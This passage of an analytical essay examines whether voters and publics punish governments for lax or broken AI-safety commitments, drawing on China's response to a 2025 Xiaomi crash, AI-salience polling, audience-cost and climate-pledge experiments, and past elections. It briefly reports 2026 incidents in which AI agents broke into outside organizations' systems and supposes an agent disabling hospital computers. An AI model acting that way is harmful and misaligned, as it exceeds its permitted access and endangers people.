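The rules on driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake a car under a driver's supervision, are a closer comparison because people wanted protection from a new technology. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi said the car had been driving itself at 116 kilometers per hour when it detected an obstacle near roadworks and warned the driver. The driver took over, but seconds later the car hit the barrier at about 97 kilometers per hour. The crash dominated Chinese social media, and people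 asked why companies had advertised such systems as "smart driving."

On April 16 the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of the car industry and told them to stop using misleading terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements, to stop testing unfinished features on customers and to get approval before changing driver-assistance systems through remote software updates. In September it published draft compulsory safety standards for them. In December the government nevertheless approved the first car models that can drive themselves under limited conditions.

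Regulators had begun part of this tightening in February, a month before the crash, when they issued a notice on driver assistance and remote updates. The April meeting was officially held to implement that notice. The crash probably made the demands stricter, brought them forward, and gave officials a reason to enforce them against powerful companies.

Public anger fell mainly on Xiaomi and its founder, Lei Jun, and the government could present itself as the public's protector. Censorship helps keep anger directed this way. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that censors often leave criticism of officials online but remove posts that could bring people onto the streets. Officials can still read deleted posts, so a complaint can influence a ministry without becoming a national debate. This makes it hard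 for foreign observers to tell whether officials are acting out of fear of the public or regulating as usual.

### Whether frontier AI could produce a similar grievance

The Xiaomi crash had identifiable victims, an obvious cause and a remedy that was easy for the state to impose. Some frontier AI failures could resemble it. If a Chinese company's AI agent disabled hospital computers in several provinces and patients died, the company would be easy to blame, and regulators could respond within weeks by restricting such agents. But if criminals used a Chinese model to help make a pathogen, people might never learn of the model's role, and officials would have good reason to hide it.

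Many people also expect the state to prevent such failures. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that people in China believe very strongly that the government will intervene if something goes badly wrong. Some parents told the Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not allow anything harmful. Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* describes a similar confidence in Beijing that the state could simply shut down a rogue AI and impose an internet blackout. As in other countries where trust is high, this confidence lowers the pressure for advance testing.

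Xi made something like a promise in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control." The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, an American research group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Xi set no deadline or test for meeting this commitment, so citizens would find it hard to show that he had broken it, even if censors let them try. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* quotes the internet regulator's 2025 safety framework, which mentioned the risk of AI "competing with humanity for control." Officials therefore recognize the danger, but most citizens seem not to be pressing them about it.

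The people who do press the leaders are mostly experts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a small group of scientists and former officials, centered on Tsinghua University, who have warned of catastrophic risks for years. In February 2025 they launched a Chinese counterpart to Britain's AI Safety Institute, but it was not set up to test Chinese companies' systems. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to take part in international discussions. Such experts can advise the leaders but cannot remove them, so they are not an audience in Weeks's sense.

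More powerful officials worry about other things. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* describes a September 13, 2026 essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention extinction. According to Mint, Chen also listed threats to Party rule and called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. A leader might anger such colleagues by letting AI weaken the Party's control, but also by being so cautious that China fell behind the United States.

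Jobs are the most likely source of a mass grievance over AI, and the government is already acting on that possibility. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* reports that on October 23 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines telling local governments to be prudent about the pace of AI adoption in labor-intensive industries. It considers this the first clear call from such a high level to slow adoption. Workers have few ways to demand more. The only legal unions belong to a state-run federation, and when workers in Shenzhen tried to organize independently in 2018, the authorities jailed some of them. The guidelines are an example of the government responding to latent opinion, but slower automation in factories would not make the most capable systems safer.

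## How high AI ranks among voters' priorities

When pollsters ask Americans to name the country's most important problem, about 1 percent mention technology of any kind. When people must choose one issue from a list that includes AI, 2 percent choose AI. AI therefore seems to have little salience for most voters, though both kinds of question can miss people who worry about a future danger.

### Gallup's monthly question

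Each month Gallup telephones a random sample of American adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. It has asked the question in some form since the 1930s, so researchers often use it to track public concerns over time.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The share of adults who named a problem in the nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology," was 1 percent in April 2026, under 0.5 percent from May to July, and 1 percent in August and September, the latest month in the table. By comparison, 38 percent named an economic problem in August and 31 percent did in September.

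The technology category covers more than AI and may include parents who complain about their children's phones. It also misses some people who are worried about AI, since someone who says "robots taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment. But only 1 percent of adults gave an answer in the unemployment category in July, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026). Even if all of them had AI in mind, the two categories together would total under 2 percent.

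Larger categories could hide more concern about AI. In the same survey, 28 percent of adults, including 38 percent of Democrats, named the government or poor leadership. A Democrat who is angry about Trump's handling of AI might answer "Trump." The published categories don't show how many people did this.

The average person also named only about 1.3 problems in July, since the answers add up to 133 percent of respondents. AI could therefore be the third most important problem for a large share of the country and still rarely be mentioned.

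### Whether the 2026 incidents moved the series

Between July and September 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into outside organizations' systems in several incidents. Most of the news about these incidents came out after Gallup finished its July interviews on July 19. The technology category rose from under 0.5 percent in July to 1 percent in August, possibly because of the incidents.

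The rise is too small to distinguish from chance. Gallup's July tables suggest that about three of the 1,200 respondents, or 0.25 percent, gave an answer in this category. Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so a published figure of 1 percent in a sample of the same size could represent anywhere from 6 to 17 people. If the unrounded August figure was exactly 1 percent, the rise was 0.75 points. The standard error of the difference between two simple random samples of 1,200 would be about 0.32 points. Gallup's margin of error is 4 points rather than the 2.8 of a simple random sample, mostly because of weighting, which raises the standard error to about 0.45. The rise is then about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the two that researchers usually require.

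Two consecutive readings of 1 percent are somewhat better evidence. If the share was 0.25 percent in each month from May to July and 1 percent in both August and September, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors. But a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 percent would round to the same published figures, and that difference would be less than one standard error. The category had also reached 1 percent before the incidents, in April 2026 and, as Gallup reported, in December 2025.

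Other events have moved the series much more. The share of adults who named war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5 percent in February 2026 to 5 percent in March and 8 percent in April. Immigration rose from 10 percent in January to 20 percent in February, then fell to 8 percent by May. If the incidents had alarmed the public nearly as much, the technology category would have risen by several points within weeks. They may have made some people think worse of AI companies or the government, but they made AI the main concern of at most a tiny share of Americans.

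### Britain and the rest of the world

The closest British equivalent is the Ipsos Issues Index, a monthly telephone survey that asks about 1,000 adults for the most important issue facing Britain, then for other important issues. According to Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), 1 percent of the 995 people interviewed from August 5 to 11 gave AI or technology as the main issue, and 3 percent mentioned it at all. Immigration led with 42 percent, followed by the economy with 32 percent, and AI came twentieth.

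British respondents named an average of 2.8 issues each, about twice as many as Gallup's respondents. Only about five people put AI or technology first, but 26 mentioned it somewhere in their answers. This suggests that Gallup would also find more Americans concerned about AI if it asked for more answers.

In Britain, 11 percent of respondents mentioned unemployment, which could hide more worry about AI there than in the United States. If a quarter of them were thinking of AI, the true share concerned about AI would be roughly double the published one, but still far below the shares for immigration or prices.

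Five percent of people in professional and managerial households mentioned AI, but none of the 117 skilled manual workers Ipsos interviewed did. This fits with AI having a small issue public, though only 26 people mentioned it, too few to describe that group with any confidence.

The British index also responds quickly to events. Ipsos' *Issues Index April 2026* (2026) put defense, foreign affairs and terrorism at 25 percent, but by August the figure had fallen to 11 percent. Concern about climate change and the environment rose five points in one month, to 13 percent, according to Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026). AI was still at 3 percent in August, after the first of the incidents, but Ipsos did those interviews before the September warnings about human extinction that seem to have raised alarm in other British polls.

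In the European Union, Eurobarometer shows people a list of issues and lets them choose up to two. People cannot choose AI if it is not on the list, and if the nearest option is something like "science and technology," they may not think of AI.

Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers 107 countries and areas and groups answers into 12 broad categories. The most common were the economy (a median of 23 percent), work (10 percent), politics and government (8 percent) and safety (7 percent). The economy ranked first in 71 countries. Gallup found that worry about work extended beyond unemployment to the quality and stability of jobs, so that category may include some anxiety about AI. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The interviews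 were too early to show whether the 2026 incidents mattered in any country, but they make it unlikely that AI was a leading concern in many countries before then.

### Important issues and bad conditions

Christopher Wlezien (2005) argues in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that answers to the "most important problem" question reflect both how much an issue matters to people and how badly they think it is going. A voter who always judges governments mainly on the economy might still name crime as the top problem during a boom. Wlezien examined answers about the economy and foreign affairs and concluded that most of the variation over time reflected how bad conditions seemed.

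Recent American data fit his argument. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,103 adults from April 20 to 26. Seventy-four percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans called inflation a very big problem. In May 2024, when a Democrat was president, the figures were 46 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans. Supporters of both parties probably cared about prices in both years, but they thought inflation was worse when the other party was in power. Similarly, the share of Republicans who called illegal immigration a very big problem fell from 73 to 60 percent in about the first 14 months of Trump's second term. Many of those who changed their answer may care about immigration as much as before but think Trump is dealing with it.

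A low figure for AI could therefore mean that people care little about it, or that they care a lot but think it is going well. The second explanation cannot account for most of the low figure, because about two-thirds of Americans say the government is doing too little to regulate AI, and a similar share disapprove of Trump's handling of it. Most people who are unhappy about AI still name a different issue.

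Another difficulty is that Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today." Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people in ten years can sincerely answer "grocery prices" and still vote for the candidate with the better plan for AI. Climate change shows a similar pattern. In the Pew survey, 63 percent of Democrats called it a very big problem, but in Gallup's April survey only 1 percent of all adults named the environment, pollution or climate change. Gallup may therefore undercount people who would vote on a future risk, but it probably misses no more than a few percent of the electorate this way, since few people follow AI closely.

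### How the type of question changes the result

A closed question offers set answers or names the issue for the respondent. Pollsters may ask people to rate each issue separately or, in what is often called forced choice, to pick one or two issues from a list. The table below compares the results for AI and for the cost of living, which ranks high in every survey. A dash means the survey's main results include no figure for AI.

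| Type of question | Survey | AI | Cost of living or inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, few answers | Gallup, US, July 2026 | under 0.5% (all technology) | 11% |
| Open-ended, several answers | Ipsos, Britain, August 2026 | 3% (AI or technology) | 21% |
| Forced choice, first of 16 issues | Puck, US, July 2026 | 2% | 29% |
| Forced choice, first or second | Puck, US, July 2026 | 4% | 45% |
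| Separate rating ("very big problem") | Pew, US, April 2026 | — | 66% |
| Choose as many as apply | ONS, Britain, April 2026 | — | 90% |

The survey results differ mostly because the questions differed. In April 2026, 11 percent of Americans named inflation to Gallup, while 66 percent called it a very big problem in Pew's survey. For unemployment, the figures were 2 and 36 percent. In Britain that month, 21 percent of people mentioned the NHS to Ipsos, while 80 percent selected it as an important issue in the ONS survey.

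Question format affects the order of the leading issues less than the percentage each receives. Napolitan News Service (2026), an American polling outlet, regularly uses both a list and an open-ended question, and economic issues have consistently ranked first in both. Gallup's method alone is therefore unlikely to explain AI's low ranking.

Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters for the news company Puck, is the most useful source here because it measured attitudes and priorities in the same people. Thirty-nine percent thought AI would do humanity more harm than good, and 4 percent chose it as the first or second biggest issue facing the country. Even if all of that 4 percent expected harm, about nine in ten of the voters who expected harm did not choose AI as one of their top two issues.

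Twenty-two percent of these voters were also unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 3 percent each for the economy and immigration. In AP-NORC's September survey, taken after most of the incidents, hardly anyone was undecided and disapproval was 20 points higher, but approval was almost the same. Some undecided voters may have come to disapprove over the summer. But Puck offered "unsure" as an answer and interviewed only likely voters, so some or all of the difference may come from the polls' different methods.

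### Which question best predicts votes

Ratings of each issue on its own are the weakest guide to how people will vote, because respondents do not have to choose between issues. The 13 percentages in the Pew survey add up to 679, so the average respondent called almost seven of the 13 problems "very big," too many for each to be a main reason for their vote. If a poll asked whether AI was a very big problem, a majority might well say yes, but that would not show whether AI would affect anyone's vote.

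Open-ended questions identify people who think of an issue without prompting, and these people are more likely to follow it and act on it. In *Issue Salience and Party Choice* (1971), David RePass let Americans name the issues that mattered to them and found that their views on those issues predicted their 1964 presidential votes almost as well as their party loyalty did. This does not show that the issues caused the votes, since some people may name an issue because their candidate talks about it.

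Forced-choice questions usefully resemble an election, in which a voter who wants both cheaper groceries and stricter AI rules may have to give up one. But they also remind people of issues they might not have thought of, so they probably overstate how many would consider AI when voting. The true share of people who considered AI a leading issue in the summer of 2026 was therefore probably between Gallup's figure of under 1 percent and Puck's 4 percent. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters, the government would lose about 0.65 points if 4 percent of voters weighed AI heavily.

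None of these questions directly measures how much an issue affects people's votes. Pollsters who asked midterm voters about AI's effect on their vote got much higher figures, partly because a voter can count AI as a factor without ranking it among the country's biggest problems. An issue can also have more political influence than its low ranking suggests. Only 2 percent of Puck's respondents chose abortion as their first or second issue, and only 2 percent chose gun rights, each fewer than chose AI. American legislators still fear voters who care about these issues, because established organizations tell those voters how each legislator has voted. The groups that campaign on AI safety are much newer, and few voters would learn from them which legislators had opposed a testing rule.

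## Experiments on whether voters punish broken promises and lax policy

Polls show that most people dislike lax AI rules and that few rank AI as their top issue, but they cannot show whether news of a particular lapse would turn voters against a government. Researchers test this with experiments that randomly vary what respondents read. Most of the relevant experiments are about military threats, trade and climate change. The climate experiments are the closest comparison because Paris Agreement pledges, like AI pledges, are not enforced.

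### Threats and retreats

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, placed experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about a foreign crisis in which the US president either stayed out from the beginning or threatened to use force and then backed down, and they rated his handling of it. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups should have been otherwise alike, and any gap between their ratings measures the effect of the empty threat. The president who backed down was rated lower under a wide range of conditions, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation before he retreated.

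If voters treat broken promises like abandoned threats, a minister who signs a vague summit declaration would lose less support by backing down than one who has repeated a specific pledge throughout a campaign. The comparison is loose, because AI pledges rarely get as much news coverage as military threats.

The president who backed down in Tomz's experiment had not only broken his word but also threatened force, which some people oppose in any case. Kertzer and Brutger separated these reactions. Suppose that 60 percent of people approve of a president who stays out, 50 percent approve of one who makes a threat and carries it out, and 40 percent approve of one who makes a threat and backs down. The usual comparison, between the first and the last, gives a penalty of 20 points. Ten of those points come from the threat, since the president who kept his word lost them too. They call this the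 belligerence cost, which is a kind of policy cost. The other ten points are the inconsistency cost. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may exaggerate how much people care about inconsistency.

Other researchers doubt that the remaining penalty reflects concern for the country's reputation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that earlier experiments mixed up a dislike of inconsistency with a judgment that the leader was incompetent. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject, so a story about a leader who breaks his word invites disapproval. If so, an experiment about a dropped AI pledge would find some disapproval even among people who don't care about AI.

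Whether voters punish a reversal may also depend on its direction. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeats an experiment by Levy and colleagues, who had found that the public punishes leaders both for abandoning a military commitment and for joining a conflict they had promised to avoid. In the repeat, conducted in July and August 2021, respondents punished leaders only for abandoning a commitment. A government that regulates AI companies after promising to leave them alone is also stepping in after promising to stay out. If voters treat the two cases alike, they would punish that government little for its inconsistency, and more harshly punish a government that dropped a testing rule.

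To separate reactions to a broken promise from reactions to the policy itself, Chaudoin compared how people responded to trade restrictions when they knew that these would break an international agreement and when they did not. People with firm views on trade hardly reacted to the agreement and judged the government by whether it did what they wanted. People without firm views reacted much more strongly to the broken promise.

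This result gives some reason to hope that AI pledges will bind governments, because many people have no firm view on particular AI policies. Someone who cannot say whether a government should test AI systems before release may still think that it should do what it promised. But people without firm views are also the least likely to follow the subject, so they would seldom learn of a broken promise on their own. The AI issue public is more likely to hear of one, but its members probably resemble Chaudoin's respondents with firm views, and would be angry about the lost rule whether or not the government had promised it to other countries.

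### What a climate pledge adds

Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine a future government. Some read that it had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years, and others that it had refused to join. Everyone then chose between no new laws and laws that would achieve the 25 percent cut but cost each household $32 a month. Seventy-eight percent of those who read about the pledge chose the laws, compared with 64 percent of the others.

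The two groups considered the same policies at the same cost, so the 14-point difference comes from the pledge. This is stronger evidence that a promise matters in itself than a fall in approval after a government breaks one, because voters may disapprove only of the new policy. However, respondents in the pledge group also read that doing nothing "would violate the pledge," which is blunter than a minister would put it. Part of the effect could also be persuasion, since a pledge shows people that their government takes the danger seriously.

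Large pledges also reduced support for ambitious policies that fell short of the target, while small pledges made modest policies more acceptable. If a government promises that no dangerous AI system will ever reach the public, a good testing law that catches most of them would look like a failure. If it promises only to consult the industry, it can keep its word while doing almost nothing, and voters will judge it by a lower standard.

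Pledges changed the majority's view mainly when a policy had a moderate cost. Most people accepted cheap measures without a pledge and rejected very expensive ones even with one. Most Americans already say they want stricter AI rules, so a pledge would probably make the most difference after opponents had persuaded people that the rules had fairly serious drawbacks, such as delaying new medicines.

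In their experiment on foreign criticism, Tingley and Tomz kept the 25 percent pledge constant and varied whether the government then passed laws that achieved the full cut, passed laws that achieved a 5 percent cut, or passed no laws and achieved no cut. Half of the 2,884 respondents also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

| What the government did after pledging a 25% cut | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
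|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Passed laws that cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Passed laws that cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

A government that cut emissions by 5 percent fell far short of its promise, yet it gained 47 of the 56 points that separate doing nothing from full compliance. Token action was therefore enough to satisfy most people. A government could try the same with AI by requiring developers to publish a safety policy without checking whether they follow it. People who heard that ministers had "passed an AI safety law" might give them most of the credit that a strict law would earn.

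Foreign criticism made a difference only in that middle case, where it reduced approval by 22 points. When the government admitted that the critics were right and promised to do more, the loss shrank to eight points, while a defiant response did little to change opinion. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. This is a reason to doubt the earlier suggestion that voters would dismiss complaints from a rival, although a rival has more to gain from slower American progress on AI than from lower American emissions.

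The respondents judged the government's actions and were not asked whether they would reelect anyone. Tingley and Tomz note that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about particular politicians, since people approve or disapprove of politicians for many other reasons.

### From disapproval to votes

Researchers can use a candidate-choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, to test whether disapproval affects votes. Respondents see pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly assigned ages, careers and policies, and choose one from each pair. Over thousands of choices, the other traits balance out, so researchers can estimate how many votes a single position gains or loses when people are weighing other traits too.

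Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, used this method to study climate targets in late 2022. In the study, 2,013 American adults read a scenario in which the United States had pledged in 2025 to cut emissions by 65 percent within ten years. Each respondent then saw ten pairs of candidates for president in 2028 and chose one from each pair. The candidates varied in 12 ways, including party, health care, taxes and immigration. Some promised to meet the target "to avert the worst effects of climate change," and others said they would not meet it, to keep energy costs low.

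Candidates who rejected the target won 47 percent of their contests on average, six points less than the 53 percent won by those who accepted it. Only a promise to cut taxes just for people with high incomes hurt candidates more, at 16 points. The six-point gap is larger than the 3.7 points the government lost in the earlier example, where 23 percent of 1,000 voters weighed AI heavily. When Casler and colleagues assumed that a quarter of respondents answered carelessly and adjusted for this, their estimate of the gap rose to about 13 points.

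The effect differed greatly by party. Rejecting the target lowered a candidate's support by 13 points among Democrats but did not lower it among Republicans, who narrowly preferred candidates who rejected the target. Party loyalty also offset much of the effect. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, Democratic respondents chose their own party's candidate 67 percent of the time, and still did so 60 percent of the time when that candidate rejected the target. Rejection was riskier in primaries, where Democrats could punish a candidate without helping the other party, and it lowered support among them by 14 points. This fits the earlier argument that a committed minority has more influence in a primary than in a general election.

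The candidate contests could not show whether voters were reacting to the broken pledge or to the policy, because every candidate who rejected the target also promised cheap energy. Two further experiments addressed this. In April 2022, the researchers asked 1,232 people about an imaginary President Smith, who had inherited the pledge and then adopted policies that either met the target or prevented the country from meeting it. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval was 0.45 lower when he missed the target. About half of these respondents were Democrats, and only 188 were Republicans. Weighting Democrats, independents and Republicans by the shares Tingley and Tomz used to represent the American public would reduce the gap to about 0.39, which is still very large.

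In April 2024, about 2,000 people read about a President Smith who had supported electric cars and renewable energy after the country made its pledge. Half of them also read that, according to independent monitors, these policies made the United States much more likely to reach its target. This raised approval by only 0.037 on the same scale, less than a tenth of the earlier gap. Casler and colleagues see the increase as evidence that keeping a pledge matters apart from the policy. That is a fair reading, but the effect is small, and part of it could have come from people who were glad to hear that the policies were working. The comparison is imperfect because nobody in the 2024 experiment read about a broken pledge, but it suggests that most of the disapproval in 2022 was a reaction to weak climate policy.

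Republicans reacted differently in the experiments on approval and on votes. They disapproved of President Smith for missing the target when they judged him alone, though much less than Democrats did, but the target made almost no difference when they chose between candidates. The mention of energy prices may have changed their minds, or other traits of the candidates may have mattered more to them. Their disapproval was a poor guide to their votes, and the same could easily be true of AI, where candidates would cite the race with China instead of the price of fuel.

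Voters also have some advantages in judging their government on climate change that they lack on AI, including clear targets such as "a cut of 65 percent by 2035." Casler and colleagues analyzed about 95,000 short television news clips about climate change and found that speakers who mentioned the Paris Agreement were about ten percentage points more likely to use words such as "meet," "fail" or "target," which describe whether governments keep their promises. They expect the penalty for breaking a pledge to weaken when the pledge is vague, as most AI pledges are.

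Voters also compare their government with those of other countries. In the 2022 experiment, average approval of a president who missed the target was 0.25 when China and Europe were meeting theirs and 0.31 when they were not. The difference came from independents. A minister who neglected AI rules could therefore find it slightly easier to defend himself if other countries were neglecting them too.

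### How a similar experiment on AI would work

Researchers could test AI policy in the same kind of contest. One candidate might promise to block the release of any frontier system that fails an independent test, while the other promises to let companies decide so that the country stays ahead of China. Both would also need positions on prices, immigration and health care, because the purpose is to learn whether voters would give up something else they want. An experiment that varied only the candidates' AI positions would mostly measure which AI policy people prefer.

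The climate results could imply either a smaller or a larger effect for AI. Climate change mattered much more to voters in 2022 than AI appears to now. Casler and colleagues cite evidence that climate change tied with immigration as the third most important issue for that year's midterm voters, so AI should matter less to people's choices. But climate change divides the parties, and Republicans' indifference lowered the average effect. Discontent over AI regulation crosses party lines, and if voters in both parties moved in the same direction, the overall effect on votes could be larger than AI's low ranking suggests.

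Researchers would also need to vary whether the country had made a pledge. If a candidate who opposes testing loses four points when there is no pledge and five when there is one, then four points of the loss are due to the policy and one to the broken pledge.

### Why asking people how they would vote is not a test

Pollsters often use a quicker method, asking people whether they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports regulating AI. Even if 80 percent said yes, the result would not show that a candidate who opposed regulation would lose votes on that scale, or at all.

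Ruth, the voter who fears AI but cares more about grocery prices, gives AI a tenth of the weight in her decision. She gives the candidate who favors regulation 6.3 out of ten overall. If he opposed regulation, she would give him only 2 out of ten on AI, and his overall score would be 5.6. She can therefore truthfully say that his support for regulation makes her more likely to vote for him, but she will still vote for his opponent, who scores 7.4.

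Many people who tell a pollster they would vote for a candidate with a particular AI policy would have voted for him anyway, or would never vote for his party. Some mean only that they like the policy. The question also names the issue, mentions no drawback and includes no rival with a better plan for prices. Because no comparison group hears about the same candidate without the AI policy, the poll can't show how much support the policy added.

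Stated importance has a similar weakness. Casler and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which 39 percent of registered voters called climate change "very important" to their vote. In their own candidate contests, a candidate's position on the climate target changed the expected vote by six points. Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things, but the second is much more useful for predicting an election.

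### The attention that an experiment supplies

All these experiments tell respondents exactly what the government promised and what it did. In Casler and colleagues' contests, people read about the climate pledge before they saw any candidates, and every candidate's profile stated a position on it. Voters have to notice what a government has done before they can punish it, and these experiments give respondents that information. Tingley and Tomz similarly say their work shows "potential effects" that depend on how much people hear about foreign criticism.

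The loss in a real election would be smaller than in an experiment because fewer voters would know that the candidate had rejected the pledge. If rejecting a pledge lowers a candidate's support by six points when every voter knows about it, the loss is about 0.6 points if a tenth of voters find out and two points if a third do. These figures assume that those who find out react like the average respondent. In practice, they would probably include more people who care a lot about the issue, who would react more strongly, and more committed partisans, who would be less likely to change their vote.

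The researchers also tended to study attentive people. Casler and colleagues removed about a fifth of their 2022 sample for failing two simple attention checks. Tingley and Tomz based their main results on people who answered at least 80 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, though they reached similar conclusions with everyone included. Inattentive people also vote, and they are less likely to have heard of a canceled testing rule.

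*Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* defines the audience as those who both pay attention and can punish the government. When an issue has little salience, the audience is interest groups and the attentive public, and members of the general public join as salience rises. An experiment that gives every respondent the same information shows how the full audience would react to a broken promise, but a minister who quietly weakens an AI rule usually faces only interest groups and the attentive public.

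Voters' attention also fades. Respondents answer minutes after reading the story, but real voters may wait two years between a broken pledge and an election, during which the government can apologize, change the subject or pass a token law. On the other hand, a short story about a fictional President Smith has no victims or pictures, so people might react much more strongly to a real AI disaster shortly before an election than respondents have to a few lines about an emissions target.

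## Past elections in which distant or technical risks were at stake

Past elections test whether voters punish governments over risks like those of frontier AI, and they are a stricter test than survey experiments. Although natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and reactor accidents differ from AI in many ways, in each case the worst harm was uncertain, experts understood it better than voters did, and governments had to act early to prevent it.

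### Disaster prevention and relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether Americans reward presidents for preventing disasters or only for helping afterward. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and estimates of the damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control and hurricane planning. For each election, they added up the federal spending each county had received in the previous three years.

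Their model predicted the vote share of the president's party in each county from spending on relief and preparedness, damage, and the party's previous result there. It also gave each county and each election its own baseline, so that a county that always votes Republican, or a year in which the president's party did badly everywhere, would not distort the estimates. It measured spending as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so each extra dollar mattered less than the one before.

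The coefficient for relief was 0.454, so raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party about 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. The coefficient for preparedness was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Even at the top of its margin of error, the same increase in preparedness spending would gain only about 0.1 points.

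Voters ignored spending on disaster preparedness, even though it was effective. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage during the next presidential term and about $15 over its lifetime. The government nevertheless spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

They also tested several explanations. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for things like clearing debris. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president had started and finished them within one term, so confusion about which president deserved credit can't explain much of this. Larger projects earned no more votes than small ones. Another possible reason, which can't be tested with these data, is that nobody can observe the damage a flood would have done without the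 levee.

Prevention is the closest match to AI safety because voters cannot tell whether a government was careful or lucky. If a compulsory test stops a company from releasing a system that could help someone make a pathogen, no epidemic occurs and most people never hear of the test. The result looks the same if the government requires no test and nobody misuses the system. Ministers therefore gain little by being careful and lose little by being lax until something goes wrong.

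The study cannot detect votes that a president gains or loses evenly across the country, because its model gives each election its own baseline. This matters for AI because a law on testing frontier models would apply everywhere, so any reward from voters would probably be national, whereas a levee benefits particular counties. The results are therefore strong evidence that local prevention projects win few votes, but weaker evidence about a prevention policy debated nationally. Healy and Malhotra themselves mention that the government spent heavily on airport security after the September 11 attacks because passengers could see it and cared about it.

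Interest in prevention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The later question counted only first choices, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

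Voters respond more strongly to what officials do after a disaster than to the disaster itself. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but reacted much more strongly to how officials responded. A government might therefore lose fewer votes for having no AI rules than for mishandling the first serious AI incident.

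### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, a mass movement in the United States campaigned for a "freeze," an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan, who was expanding the American arsenal, opposed the freeze. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, a sympathetic history by Wittner, describes a rally of nearly a million people in New York in June 1982. That fall, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the electorate. They passed in nine of the ten states and all but three of the localities. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent supported a freeze and 20 percent opposed it.

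Democrats made large gains in Congress in the same elections. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012) partly credits the freeze, but unemployment was above 10 percent, which is enough for a president's party to lose seats. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), broadcast on television the week before the vote, described the economy as the most talked-about issue and the freeze as another prominent one.

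The nuclear freeze ballot measures are weak evidence of how much the issue affected votes for Congress, because voters could support a freeze without giving up anything else they wanted. In New Jersey, 66 percent voted for a freeze, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, but the measure was advisory and also proposed using the savings for tax cuts and human services.

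The 1984 presidential election was a better test, because the Democratic platform included the freeze and Reagan still opposed it. He won 49 of the 50 states and about 59 percent of the vote. If 72 percent of all voters supported a freeze, at most 28 percent did not, so at least 31 percent supported it and voted for Reagan. That is more than half of his supporters. This assumes that opinion had not changed since 1983 and that voters resembled the adults in the polls, but even a much lower figure would mean that millions of people who said they supported a freeze voted for a candidate who opposed it.

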